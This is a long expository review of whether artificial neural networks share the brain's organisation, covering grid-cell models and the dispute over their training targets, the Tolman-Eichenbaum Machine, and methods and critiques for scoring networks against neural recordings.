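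Wiring neurons to neighbouring frequencies improved accuracy on new recordings, but not when the researchers scrambled the order of the frequencies before assigning them. Wiring neurons to particular directions of motion helped networks recognise gestures but not objects, while wiring them to patches of the picture helped with objects but not gestures. More complex neurons benefited less, and with the most memory units the advantage on spoken digits disappeared.

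The designers chose the wiring in these tests, so Adorante and colleagues also connected every neuron to all the frequencies and penalised large input weights. Most of these weights fell to zero, and many neurons became selective for a limited band of frequencies. Accuracy improved but stayed below that of the designed wiring.

Like the energy constraints in the previous section, this result shows that a general biological pressure can change what units learn. But the selective bands were broad and overlapping, so sparseness produced only a rough version of the useful organisation. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a parallel case, with smaller and more readable circuits than dense models.

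### Local learning

In backpropagation, the change to a weight is

Δw = −ηδx

where x is the activity of the sending unit and δ measures how the loss would change if the receiving unit's total input rose slightly. A synapse has direct access to the sender's activity. The difficulty for a brain is getting a suitable δ to each cell, because δ depends on everything that happens in later layers.

Dendrites may help neurons learn by keeping the teaching signal separate from the cell's ordinary input. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) reviews learning rules that use this separation. In some models, a dendritic compartment represents the error explicitly, while in others the error only influences the cell's activity. In both cases, each synapse can learn from signals available in its own cell.

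Max and colleagues assign the errors to separate neurons instead. In support, they cite mismatch responses, which occur when an input differs from what the brain expected. Researchers have recorded these responses in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and some evidence links them to pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The recordings suggest that brains calculate errors, but do not prove that these errors train synapses as backpropagation requires.

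If the brain approximates backpropagation, this part of the fifth premise becomes weaker. A local rule that made the same weight changes as backpropagation would produce the same code, given the same architecture, starting weights and data. The brain's learning rule could explain why brains factorise and networks don't only if it differed from backpropagation in a way that favours separate codes. One candidate is target learning, in which neurons change their synapses so that they need less feedback to reach a target pattern of activity. Experiments have not yet established which kind of rule the cortex uses.

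## Whether trained networks reproduce grid cells

Differences in units and learning rules would matter less if artificial networks still developed the same kinds of cell as brains. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced spots as an animal moves around, are the best-studied test case. Several groups have reported grid-like units in networks trained to navigate, but critics argue that the grids result from the training targets the researchers chose.

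### How grid cells track position

A grid cell fires at spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells in the same module share a spacing and an orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole floor. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

Most theorists think grid cells serve path integration, the tracking of position from one's own movements. A one-dimensional example shows why modules would make this easy. Suppose an animal walks along a corridor marked in equal steps. Module A has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, each firing at every fifth step. Module B has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, each firing at every seventh. At step 12, cell 2 of A and cell 5 of B are active. When the animal moves one step forward, the activity in each module moves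 on by one cell, returning to 0 after the last. Each module follows this rule everywhere in the corridor, without information from the other.

The two modules distinguish 35 positions with 12 cells, whereas 35 place cells would be needed if each fired at a single position. Cells with several irregularly placed firing spots could also use fewer cells than that. But then the active cell and the movement would no longer determine which cell fires next, and the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination of active cells.

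The modular code is factorised in the subspace sense, although its factors are positions within two repeating cycles, which aren't apparent from looking at the corridor. Reading a single position from the code takes a nonlinear step. The outputs of A's cell 2 and B's cell 5 add up to 2 at step 12 and to 1 wherever only one of them is active, so a later neuron needs a threshold to respond only at step 12.

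In hand-designed circuits, conjunctive cells pass activity from one grid cell to the next. Each conjunctive cell fires when a particular grid cell is active and the animal is heading in a particular direction, and it excites the grid cell that should be active next. The entorhinal cortex contains cells that combine a grid pattern with a heading direction, and estimates of their connections fit this scheme.

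### The first grid-like units

In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained on path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues then proposed a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They also criticised the earlier results because Cueva and Wei's lattices were square and the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

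Sorscher and colleagues trained a network to track a simulated animal's position in a square arena from the animal's velocity at each moment. The network's target output was the activity of simulated place cells, which the researchers supplied. They used ReLU units, whose activity can't be negative, and penalised large weights. Many units developed regular hexagonal grids, and the network kept tracking position when the animal walked beyond the walls of the training arena. Removing the most grid-like units damaged its tracking far more than removing the least grid-like ones.

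The shape of the simulated place cells also mattered. When the place cells had broad firing fields, the hidden units developed square grid patterns. Adding a ring of inhibition around each place cell's firing field made the patterns irregular. Hexagonal patterns appeared when the researchers combined this inhibition with non-negative activity. This was true of three quite different architectures, one of which did no path integration.

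### Why the target needs a surround

An ordinary place field is close to a bell curve. A field with a surround is a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wider, shallower one. At a distance d from the centre of the field, its value is

p(d) = a₁ exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − a₂ exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

where a₁ and a₂ are the heights of the two curves and σ₁ and σ₂ their widths. Any such pattern is a sum of waves. In one dimension, the wave with spatial frequency k has a strength proportional to

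a₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − a₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The table compares a bell curve of height 1 and width 1 with the same curve minus another of height 0.5 and width 2.

| Spatial frequency k | Strength in the bell curve | Strength in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variation) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The hidden units have to reproduce the place cells' activity through one set of weights, so the theory predicts they will learn the strongest waves. For the bell curve, the strongest "wave" is flat, so it has no spacing. Subtracting the wider curve removes the low frequencies and leaves a peak at 0.96, or a spacing of about 6.5.

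On a floor, waves with this spacing can run in any direction, and different combinations of them produce square, irregular or hexagonal patterns. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a penalty on negative activity favours three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which produce a hexagonal grid. The reason can be calculated in a similar way to the energy theory of separate codes. For patterns with a standard deviation of 1, the smallest constant that keeps a unit's activity from going below zero is 1.22 for three suitably aligned waves, compared with 1.41 for a single wave and 2 for two waves at right angles, so the hexagonal pattern needs the least extra activity.

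### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells when researchers don't choose the target output with grid cells in mind. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, training method and target. Some networks had to output coordinates, while others had to output place cell activity with place fields of various shapes.

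Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units. The test was lenient, since a network counted as having grid cells if even one unit was sufficiently grid-like. The search also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. Even so, networks trained to output position as coordinates or plain bell curves did not develop grids.

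The training target that produced grid cells was more specific than the published descriptions suggested. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier papers described a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but the code used a difference of softmaxes, which first rescales each Gaussian so that the activity of all the place cells adds up to one. Two Gaussians of equal height cancel exactly at the centre of the field, where a place cell should be most active, and networks trained on that version did not form grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then searched the range of heights in which the theory allows grids, but only one of 1,086 runs was more grid-like than networks trained on the softmax version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds failed.

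The firing fields of real place cells vary in width, and many cells have several fields. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as well but formed no grids. Networks that did form grids almost always had a single module, and its spacing depended on the width chosen for the simulated place cells' firing fields.

### The reply and the second answer

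The reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022), rejected the claim that the results were fragile, arguing that hexagonal grids appear robustly where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this conceded their main point. They objected less to fine-tuning than to attributing grids to path integration when the grids came from the target. The theory describes which waves the target contains and doesn't involve velocity. Simple autoencoders trained on such targets also form grids, even though they receive no velocity signal.

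They also disputed the theory's accuracy. The reply had tested target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres, but across widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids appeared at some widths and not at others. Switching to ReLU units made the patterns more hexagonal, as predicted, but increased their square symmetry even more. New code from Sorscher's group produced square lattices from plain bell curves, but only with a different architecture that randomly silenced half of the grid-like layer's units during training. With less silencing, the lattices disappeared but path integration was unaffected.

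The two sides disagree more about how to describe the mechanism than about what it is. In the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues state that a surround is essential and acknowledge that grid cells alone don't imply path integration. But in the paper's highlights they mention only path integration and non-negative firing, which makes the result seem more general than it is.

Path integration seems to affect grid orientation. Models that only encode position tend to produce two groups of grids oriented 30 degrees apart, whereas cells in a real module share nearly the same orientation. Adding path integration aligns the grids.

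The dispute suggests that a brain-like unit in any network is evidence that the network and the brain share a solution only if researchers did not build the unit's distinctive properties into the training target. The spacing of the grids in these networks is therefore not evidence, because the target fixed it. Their hexagonal shape is somewhat better evidence because it depends on non-negative activity, a constraint that real neurons share, but it also required a surround that real place cells lack.

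### Networks without place-cell targets

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed positions from the target in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*. Their network of 2,048 units received partly masked sensory observations and signals about its own turning and speed, and had to predict the next observation. Half of the units received these inputs directly. Each unit could either excite others or inhibit them, but not both, as is normal for cortical neurons.

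After training, 58 units met the researchers' criterion for grid cells and 307 met their criterion for place cells. The place cells formed first, as they do in young rats. In a maze of narrow corridors, the grids broke into fragments, which also happens in rats.

The formation of grid cells depended on biological details of the network. When Wang and colleagues let each unit both excite and inhibit others, the number of grid cells fell from 58 to 3. When they gave each unit an adjustable constant, which can lower activity without inhibition from other units, no units met the criterion for grid cells. Grid cells still formed without the motion signals, presumably because the network could infer movement from the changing observations.

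This result passes the test better than the earlier ones because the target contained no grids, place cells or coordinates. But the number of grid cells was less stable than the number of place cells. Across ten random seeds, the network produced an average of 299 place cells, with a standard deviation of 5, but only 30 grid cells, with a standard deviation of 19. The network also formed only one module, and the researchers chose the constraints after a simpler combination of existing models had produced stripes and irregular patches instead of grids.

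### Where the theory stands

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed two decades of theories for the journal eLife. They conclude that grid cells make sense as a code that represents position accurately, supports path integration and respects biological constraints such as low, non-negative firing rates. When neurons are scarce, the best code depends on two further choices:

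| How the theory scores accuracy | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

A linear score keeps improving as the codes for two positions move further apart, even if the positions are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear score improves only when the code separates positions that are still easy to confuse, which favours combinations of modules, as in the corridor example. With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases.

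The theory explains hexagonal fields, aligned modules and the presence of several modules, but not conjunctive cells. The models that best reproduce multiple modules use a different set of weights for each movement, so conjunctive cells have no role in them. Ordinary recurrent networks seem to use another mechanism. Schøyen and colleagues, and Pettersen and colleagues, found that units firing in stripes tracked position and that their networks could do so without grid units. Sorscher and colleagues had found that their network depended on its grid units, so even networks trained on similar tasks may not share a mechanism.

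eLife published the review alongside comments from three reviewers, all of whom thought that it overstated the experimental link between grid cells and path integration. In rodents, it is hard to separate path integration from other ways of navigating. Grids also become distorted in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals can still keep track of their position to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, though they still think the combined evidence favours path integration.

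One reviewer objected that real modules are less uniform than the theory assumes. A cell's peak firing rate differs from one spot to another, and orientation and spacing vary slightly within a module. This weakens the case for rejecting models whose grids don't align perfectly. Dorrell and Whittington accepted that the variation needs an explanation and suggested that a system might need to track position only up to some level of error. The reviewer also suggested that several modules might exist for a reason unrelated to the theory. Dorrell and Whittington replied that their explanation is the simplest available, but acknowledged it could be wrong.

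Another reviewer raised the concern at the centre of the earlier dispute, that researchers may favour their own hypothesis if they use a model to discover what grid cells are for while also adjusting its parameters until grids appear. Dorrell and Whittington disagreed that a theory must keep these two steps separate. They argued that a model that works only with specific parameters can still be useful if researchers report how narrow the range is. That is reasonable for a theory of the brain, but such a model isn't good evidence that ordinary training leads to brain-like codes.

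### Building in the factorisation

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, instead separated two factors by design. The first is structure, such as how places connect in a room or how people are related in a family. The second is sensory content, which is what the system encounters at each point. Someone who knows how families work can infer that Fran is Bob's niece after learning that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, whoever these people are.

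The machine moves from point to point on a map and predicts what it will encounter next. It has three groups of units:

- Structural units represent the current location. Learned weights update them after each move, and the same weights apply in every environment.
- Sensory units represent what is at that location.
- Memory units are active only when their structural and sensory inputs are both active.

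The memory units bind content to location, much as the table of products bound colours to shapes. Fast-changing connections between them store what is at each location in the current environment, so a new environment requires new memories while the rules stay the same. On one small map, an 18-step path that visits every place is enough to infer all 42 links between neighbours.

This is explicit factorisation, and the design copies the brain, where the medial part of the entorhinal cortex handles mainly spatial information, the lateral part handles mainly sensory information, and the hippocampus combines them. The resemblance at that level was therefore built in. But the researchers did not specify how the structural units should represent location, and after training many resembled grid cells or fired in bands. These units kept their spacing and their relationships to one another in new environments,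 as real grid cells do. The memory units resembled place cells, and their firing locations changed in new environments. When the simulated animal tended to stay near walls or approach objects, some structural units responded to borders or to an object's distance and direction, as other cells recorded in the entorhinal cortex do.

Some features of the grids came from the set-up. Whittington and colleagues divided their model into parallel streams, which encouraged separate modules. The hexagonal examples came from maps where each place had six neighbours, a symmetry that may have favoured hexagons.

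The machine also made a prediction about how place cells change between environments. When an animal enters a new environment, its place cells start firing in new locations, which researchers had commonly thought were random. In the machine, a memory unit can move only to a location where its structural input is active, so a grid cell that fires strongly at a place cell's preferred location in one environment should also tend to fire strongly at that place cell's preferred location in the next.

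Whittington and colleagues tested this on other teams' recordings of grid and place cells measured together. The correlation between environments was 0.32 across 115 pairs of cells in rats and 0.27 across 64 pairs in mice, both significantly higher than with shuffled locations. The correlation for the machine's own units was 0.31. These correlations are modest, as one would expect if each place cell receives input from several modules. They support the view that the hippocampus combines separate codes for structure and content. But since the designers built that separation into the machine, the results don't show that an ordinary network would learn it.

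## Whether predicting brain recordings shows a shared organisation

Looking for grid cells in a network tests for only one kind of cell, and researchers had to know in advance what to look for. A more general method is to test how well a network's activity predicts recordings from a brain that receives the same inputs. Networks trained on images predict responses in the higher visual cortex better than any other models do. Many researchers take this as a sign that networks and brains organise information in similar ways.

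### How researchers score a network against a brain

Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person. They record spikes from neurons, or use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track blood flow in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. For each neuron or voxel, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best fits the responses to some of the pictures. They then use those weights to predict the responses to the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, or the share of variance explained. Many studies divide this score by a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much responses to the same picture vary.

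Suppose a neuron's firing rate, relative to its average, is 2c − 3s, where c stands for colour and s for shape. Three networks with two units each can all predict it:

| The network's two units | Weights that fit the neuron | Sum of squared weights | Angle between colour and shape directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | 2 and −3 | 13 | 90° |
| (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2 | 3.54 and −0.71 | 13 | 90° |
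| c + s and s | 2 and −5 | 29 | 45° |

The predictions are identical for every picture, although only the first network has a separate unit for each factor. Later weights can undo any invertible mixing of the units, as in the linear networks Braun and colleagues studied, so the mixing changes the best weights but not the predictions.

Most studies use ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights. Rotation doesn't affect this penalty, but other kinds of mixing do. The penalty puts the third network at a disadvantage here, but would favour it for a neuron that follows 2c + 3s, because the regression would need weights of only 2 and 1.

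Even a joint code for the nine coloured shapes can score perfectly unless researchers test it on combinations they left out when fitting the weights.

### Matching single units with single neurons

To compare how codes are arranged, researchers need a score that does change with mixing. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 159 neurons from two monkeys looking at 2,100 photographs of faces. The neurons were in a face-selective part of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The researchers trained β-VAEs, networks with a training penalty that favours disentangled codes, on mirror images of mostly the same photographs.

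They predicted each neuron's activity from all of a network's units, using a form of regression that sets unneeded weights to zero. Their alignment score is high when one unit has most of the regression weight. A neuron that responds only to colour would align well with the first network in the table but poorly with the second, where predicting its activity would require equal weights on both units.

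The β-VAEs aligned better than every alternative, including ordinary autoencoders, image classifiers and a largely hand-designed model of faces. They did as well as similarly sized subsets of the monkeys' own neurons. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a measure of disentanglement. The researchers could also reconstruct faces left out of the network's training from just 12 neurons, one for each unit. An ordinary autoencoder needed 30 neurons and an ordinary VAE needed 27, and their reconstructions were no better.

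Alignment fell sharply when Higgins and colleagues replaced the real neurons with artificial ones, each a positively weighted average of all 159 real neurons. The drop is strong evidence against such heavy mixing, but real neurons might still combine two or three factors each.

Alignment also measures how concentrated the weights are, not how accurate the prediction is. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the hand-designed model for only about 10% of the neurons. The pictures were cropped, greyscale, front-facing portraits, so the result may not extend to ordinary scenes. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, which applied similar networks to the human face-processing system, found that even for faces the networks seemed to miss details such as the relative position and size of the eyes, which earlier work had found to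 be encoded in monkeys' face-selective areas.

### Factorised networks predict better

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, tested the looser definition of factorisation, in which each factor has its own orthogonal subspace. Their measure for a factor is

factorisation = 1 − (variance it causes within the other factors' subspace) / (all the variance it causes)

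The first two networks in the table score 1. The third scores 0.5, because half of the variance that shape causes lies along the colour direction.

Lindsey and Issa calculated factorisation for background, lighting, camera viewpoint and object pose by changing one at a time in a set of 4,000 pictures. They then compared many networks with 12 datasets from monkeys and humans, covering recordings from neurons, fMRI and patterns of object recognition errors. Training increased factorisation of all four factors, and more factorised networks consistently predicted the data better.

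A network can also protect object recognition by ignoring a factor. Ignoring background and lighting correlated with better predictions of brain recordings, but ignoring pose and viewpoint did not. The most brain-like networks apparently keep information about an object's pose in a subspace where it doesn't interfere with identifying the object.

Lindsey and Issa present the correlations in charts and give no single number for the size of the effect. They do report that factorisation and classification accuracy together were significantly better than accuracy alone at predicting which networks would match the brain best.

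This result seems to conflict with the table, where the third network is less factorised than the first but predicts the neuron equally well. Factorisation can't improve an unpenalised fit if the network contains the same information either way. The link between factorisation and prediction must therefore come from the ridge penalty, the limited number of pictures, or some other property that factorised networks tend to share. But the researchers found the same pattern when they compared tables of similarities between pictures. These similarities do depend on the angles between factors, so this comparison is better evidence that the cortex itself has a factorised geometry.

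The most direct evidence came from the monkeys' neurons alone. Factorisation of an object's identity from its position and background increased between V4, an intermediate visual area, and IT. Lindsey and Issa then altered the recorded data, rotating the differences between objects so that they lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. The amount of variation within and between objects stayed the same, but a linear decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. The angles between these two kinds of variation therefore matter to a linear decoder, though the test doesn't show that later brain areas use one.

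### Undoing superposition

Unlike the mixing in the table, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, cannot be reversed by a linear step. When three features share two units, no weighted sum of the units can track one feature and ignore the other two. A network could therefore contain the features that drive a neuron and still predict the neuron's activity badly.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two image networks and used the resulting features, instead of the original units, to predict fMRI responses in the higher visual cortex. Prediction improved by 13.9% for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures are for one person, but the other three people analysed showed similar patterns.

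Superposition distorts comparisons of single units even more. Suppose one network gives each feature its own unit and another mixes n features equally in each unit. The best correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features, even though both networks represent the same features.

The improvement in brain prediction suggests that some networks have more in common with the cortex than comparing their raw units shows. But Longon and colleagues can't check which features the networks use, and they acknowledge that the sparse autoencoders may have constructed new ones. The improvement is also weak evidence of how these features are arranged across neurons, because each voxel averages over many neurons.

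### Different measures, different rankings

Longon and colleagues also compared two copies of the same network after replacing the units of both with sparse-autoencoder features. This usually raised the score for one-to-one matching but lowered the score for linear regression. They suggest that errors from the two autoencoders add up, and that one-to-one matching still improves because superposition had harmed it so much. They also cite a 2024 study by Soni and colleagues, which concluded that the choice of similarity measure strongly affects how well networks appear to match brains.

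The ranking of the models also reversed in the face experiment. The β-VAE matched single neurons better than the hand-designed model did, but the full hand-designed model explained more of the variance across the whole population. Both rankings are valid because matching single neurons measures how the codes are arranged, while explained variance measures how much information they share.

### The critics' case

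Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues started the main debate with *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They argued that researchers should judge models by whether they explain the results of controlled experiments, instead of ranking them by how well they predict.

Their main concern is confounding, in which a network predicts a response from the wrong feature because that feature usually accompanies the right one. For example, people recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image classifiers rely on texture. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, a network represents only texture, and shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 in the test photographs. The network will explain 81% of the neuron's variance in those photographs, but none of it if the researchers choose pictures in which shape and texture vary independently.

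Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found a confound in one of the datasets behind Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict the visual system. The pictures in the dataset show objects pasted onto random backgrounds. They fitted the weights in the usual way, then tested four networks on 168 pairs of pictures. In one condition, the network and the monkey saw the same picture. In the other, the network saw the same object from the same viewpoint but on a different background. The networks explained less than half as much of the variance when the backgrounds differed.

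So a large part of the score doesn't measure object recognition, which the benchmark is meant to assess. This doesn't mean the networks represent backgrounds wrongly. If the monkeys' neurons also respond to backgrounds, as Lindsey and Issa's results suggest, a network given the wrong background should predict their responses badly.

Two other studies show that good predictions reveal little about a network's design. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 pictures of objects, and all nine predicted the responses well after training and fitting. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict fMRI responses from the first four visual areas. These networks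 could predict the responses without learning a hierarchy, even though the brain processes images in stages and the layers of ordinary image networks tend to line up with those stages.

### The defenders' reply

Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (2023) that the failure of particular networks doesn't refute neural networks in general. Researchers can use networks to express many different hypotheses about vision, and each failure helps them build a better model. For instance, the discovery that classifiers rely on texture led to training methods that make them rely more on larger-scale structure.

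Golan and colleagues also argue that networks are easier to test than verbal theories because a network makes a prediction for any picture. Researchers can design pictures on which two networks disagree and see which network's predictions better match people's responses. Golan and colleagues see benchmarks and controlled experiments as two ends of a range, and want models that succeed across all of it. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, likewise want both prediction and explanation.

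In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they ever wanted to abandon neural networks. They agree that controlled experiments also test predictions. They object to predictions from data collected without manipulating any variables, because even a perfect score would not show which features produced it.

Bowers and colleagues also discuss an experiment that went beyond correlation. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a linear transformation of a person's brain responses to the same picture. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one test and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Noise in the brain recordings could account for much of this drop. The remaining accuracy shows that the network could use some of the brain's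 information, but Bowers and colleagues point out that a confound could also produce this result.

The critics have the better argument about shared organisation. If neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, then it makes sense to ask whether a particular network resembles the brain, but not whether networks as a class do. A benchmark score alone can't establish which of a network's features the brain shares. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses the critics' demand for severe tests, which would probably expose a claim of similarity if it were false.

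### Whether stronger models predict better

For some years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted activity in the visual cortex better, but that trend has weakened. Lindsey and Issa found that predictions stopped improving above a certain accuracy and sometimes got worse. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argued that larger and more accurate networks were becoming worse models of biological vision. The trend may differ for behaviour, since Wichmann and colleagues pointed to a transformer trained on four billion images that did much better on behavioural benchmarks.

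Lindsey and Issa found that the decline disappeared when they combined a network's accuracy with how well it factorised pose, so some accurate networks may match the brain poorly because they entangle pose with identity. Longon and colleagues speculate that the best classifiers have more superposition, which would hide their similarity to the brain.

The training objective may matter too. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, used fMRI recordings from eight people to measure how variance was spread over the directions of activity in each visual area. In most areas it followed a power law, with the nth largest direction carrying about 1/n as much variance as the largest, but in some higher areas it did not. A network trained on unlabelled pictures also showed a power law, but no longer did after the researchers trained it further to classify images,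 even though its accuracy rose.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that higher visual areas and fine-tuned networks have both specialised. The comparison is loose, because a code can depart from a power law in many ways, and two codes with the same spread of variance can represent different factors. But the experiment shows that training a network to classify better can make its geometry less like that of most of the visual areas they measured.

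### Language models

Researchers score language models in the same way, using recordings of people who read or listen to sentences. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to written sentences. Bowers and colleagues found in the paper's appendices that the explainable variance was only 4 to 10% of the total in three of the four datasets. Correcting for noise is reasonable, since no model can predict it. But when so little reliable signal remains, predicting nearly all of it is a weak test that quite different models may pass.

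The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than activity within them, so the score must partly reflect something that isn't specific to language. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a cautionary study by Meijer, in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Signals that drift slowly often correlate by accident, so researchers need to check that a language model's score doesn't come only from such drift.

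Another study, by Caucheteux and colleagues in 2022, drew strong conclusions about human language from a model that accounted for about 0.4% of the variance in fMRI responses to spoken sentences. In controlled tests of behaviour, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the probability a language model assigns to each word does not explain how much difficulty people have with temporarily ambiguous sentences.

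These studies used much weaker models than today's, so they are a poor guide to how current models would score. Stronger models would not solve the problems with interpretation, however, because those problems come from the scoring method and from the recordings, which can be noisy.

### What a high score supports

A model's success at predicting brain recordings isn't direct evidence that it behaves similarly. Researchers have to compare behaviour separately. The pattern of errors is more informative than overall accuracy, because two systems that are each right 90% of the time might fail on entirely different pictures.

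For population codes, a high regression score is good evidence that a weighted sum of the network's activity can extract information related to the brain's responses. If the researchers have ruled out confounds, it is also evidence that both systems represent some of the same features. It doesn't show that both systems arrange those features in the same way. If the two systems' similarity tables resemble each other, that is evidence that their distances and angles are similar, which bears more directly on whether both codes are factorised in the subspace sense.

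Regression scores provide almost no evidence of shared organisation at the level of single units, because many different arrangements of units give the same score. One-to-one matching is the appropriate test, and the β-VAE results support a partial match for faces. Even a perfect match would show only that the units respond to the same factors, not that they compute their responses in the same way, since an artificial unit could follow the same factor as a neuron without having anything like its dendrites.

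Prediction scores are least informative about circuits and learning rules, because nine different architectures all predicted brain recordings successfully. Bowers and colleagues note that brain damage can remove a person's colour vision but not their perception of motion, or leave them able to see still objects but not moving ones. This is evidence that the brain has partly separate mechanisms for colour and motion. To find out whether a network also has separate mechanisms, researchers would have to damage parts of it and see which abilities fail together.
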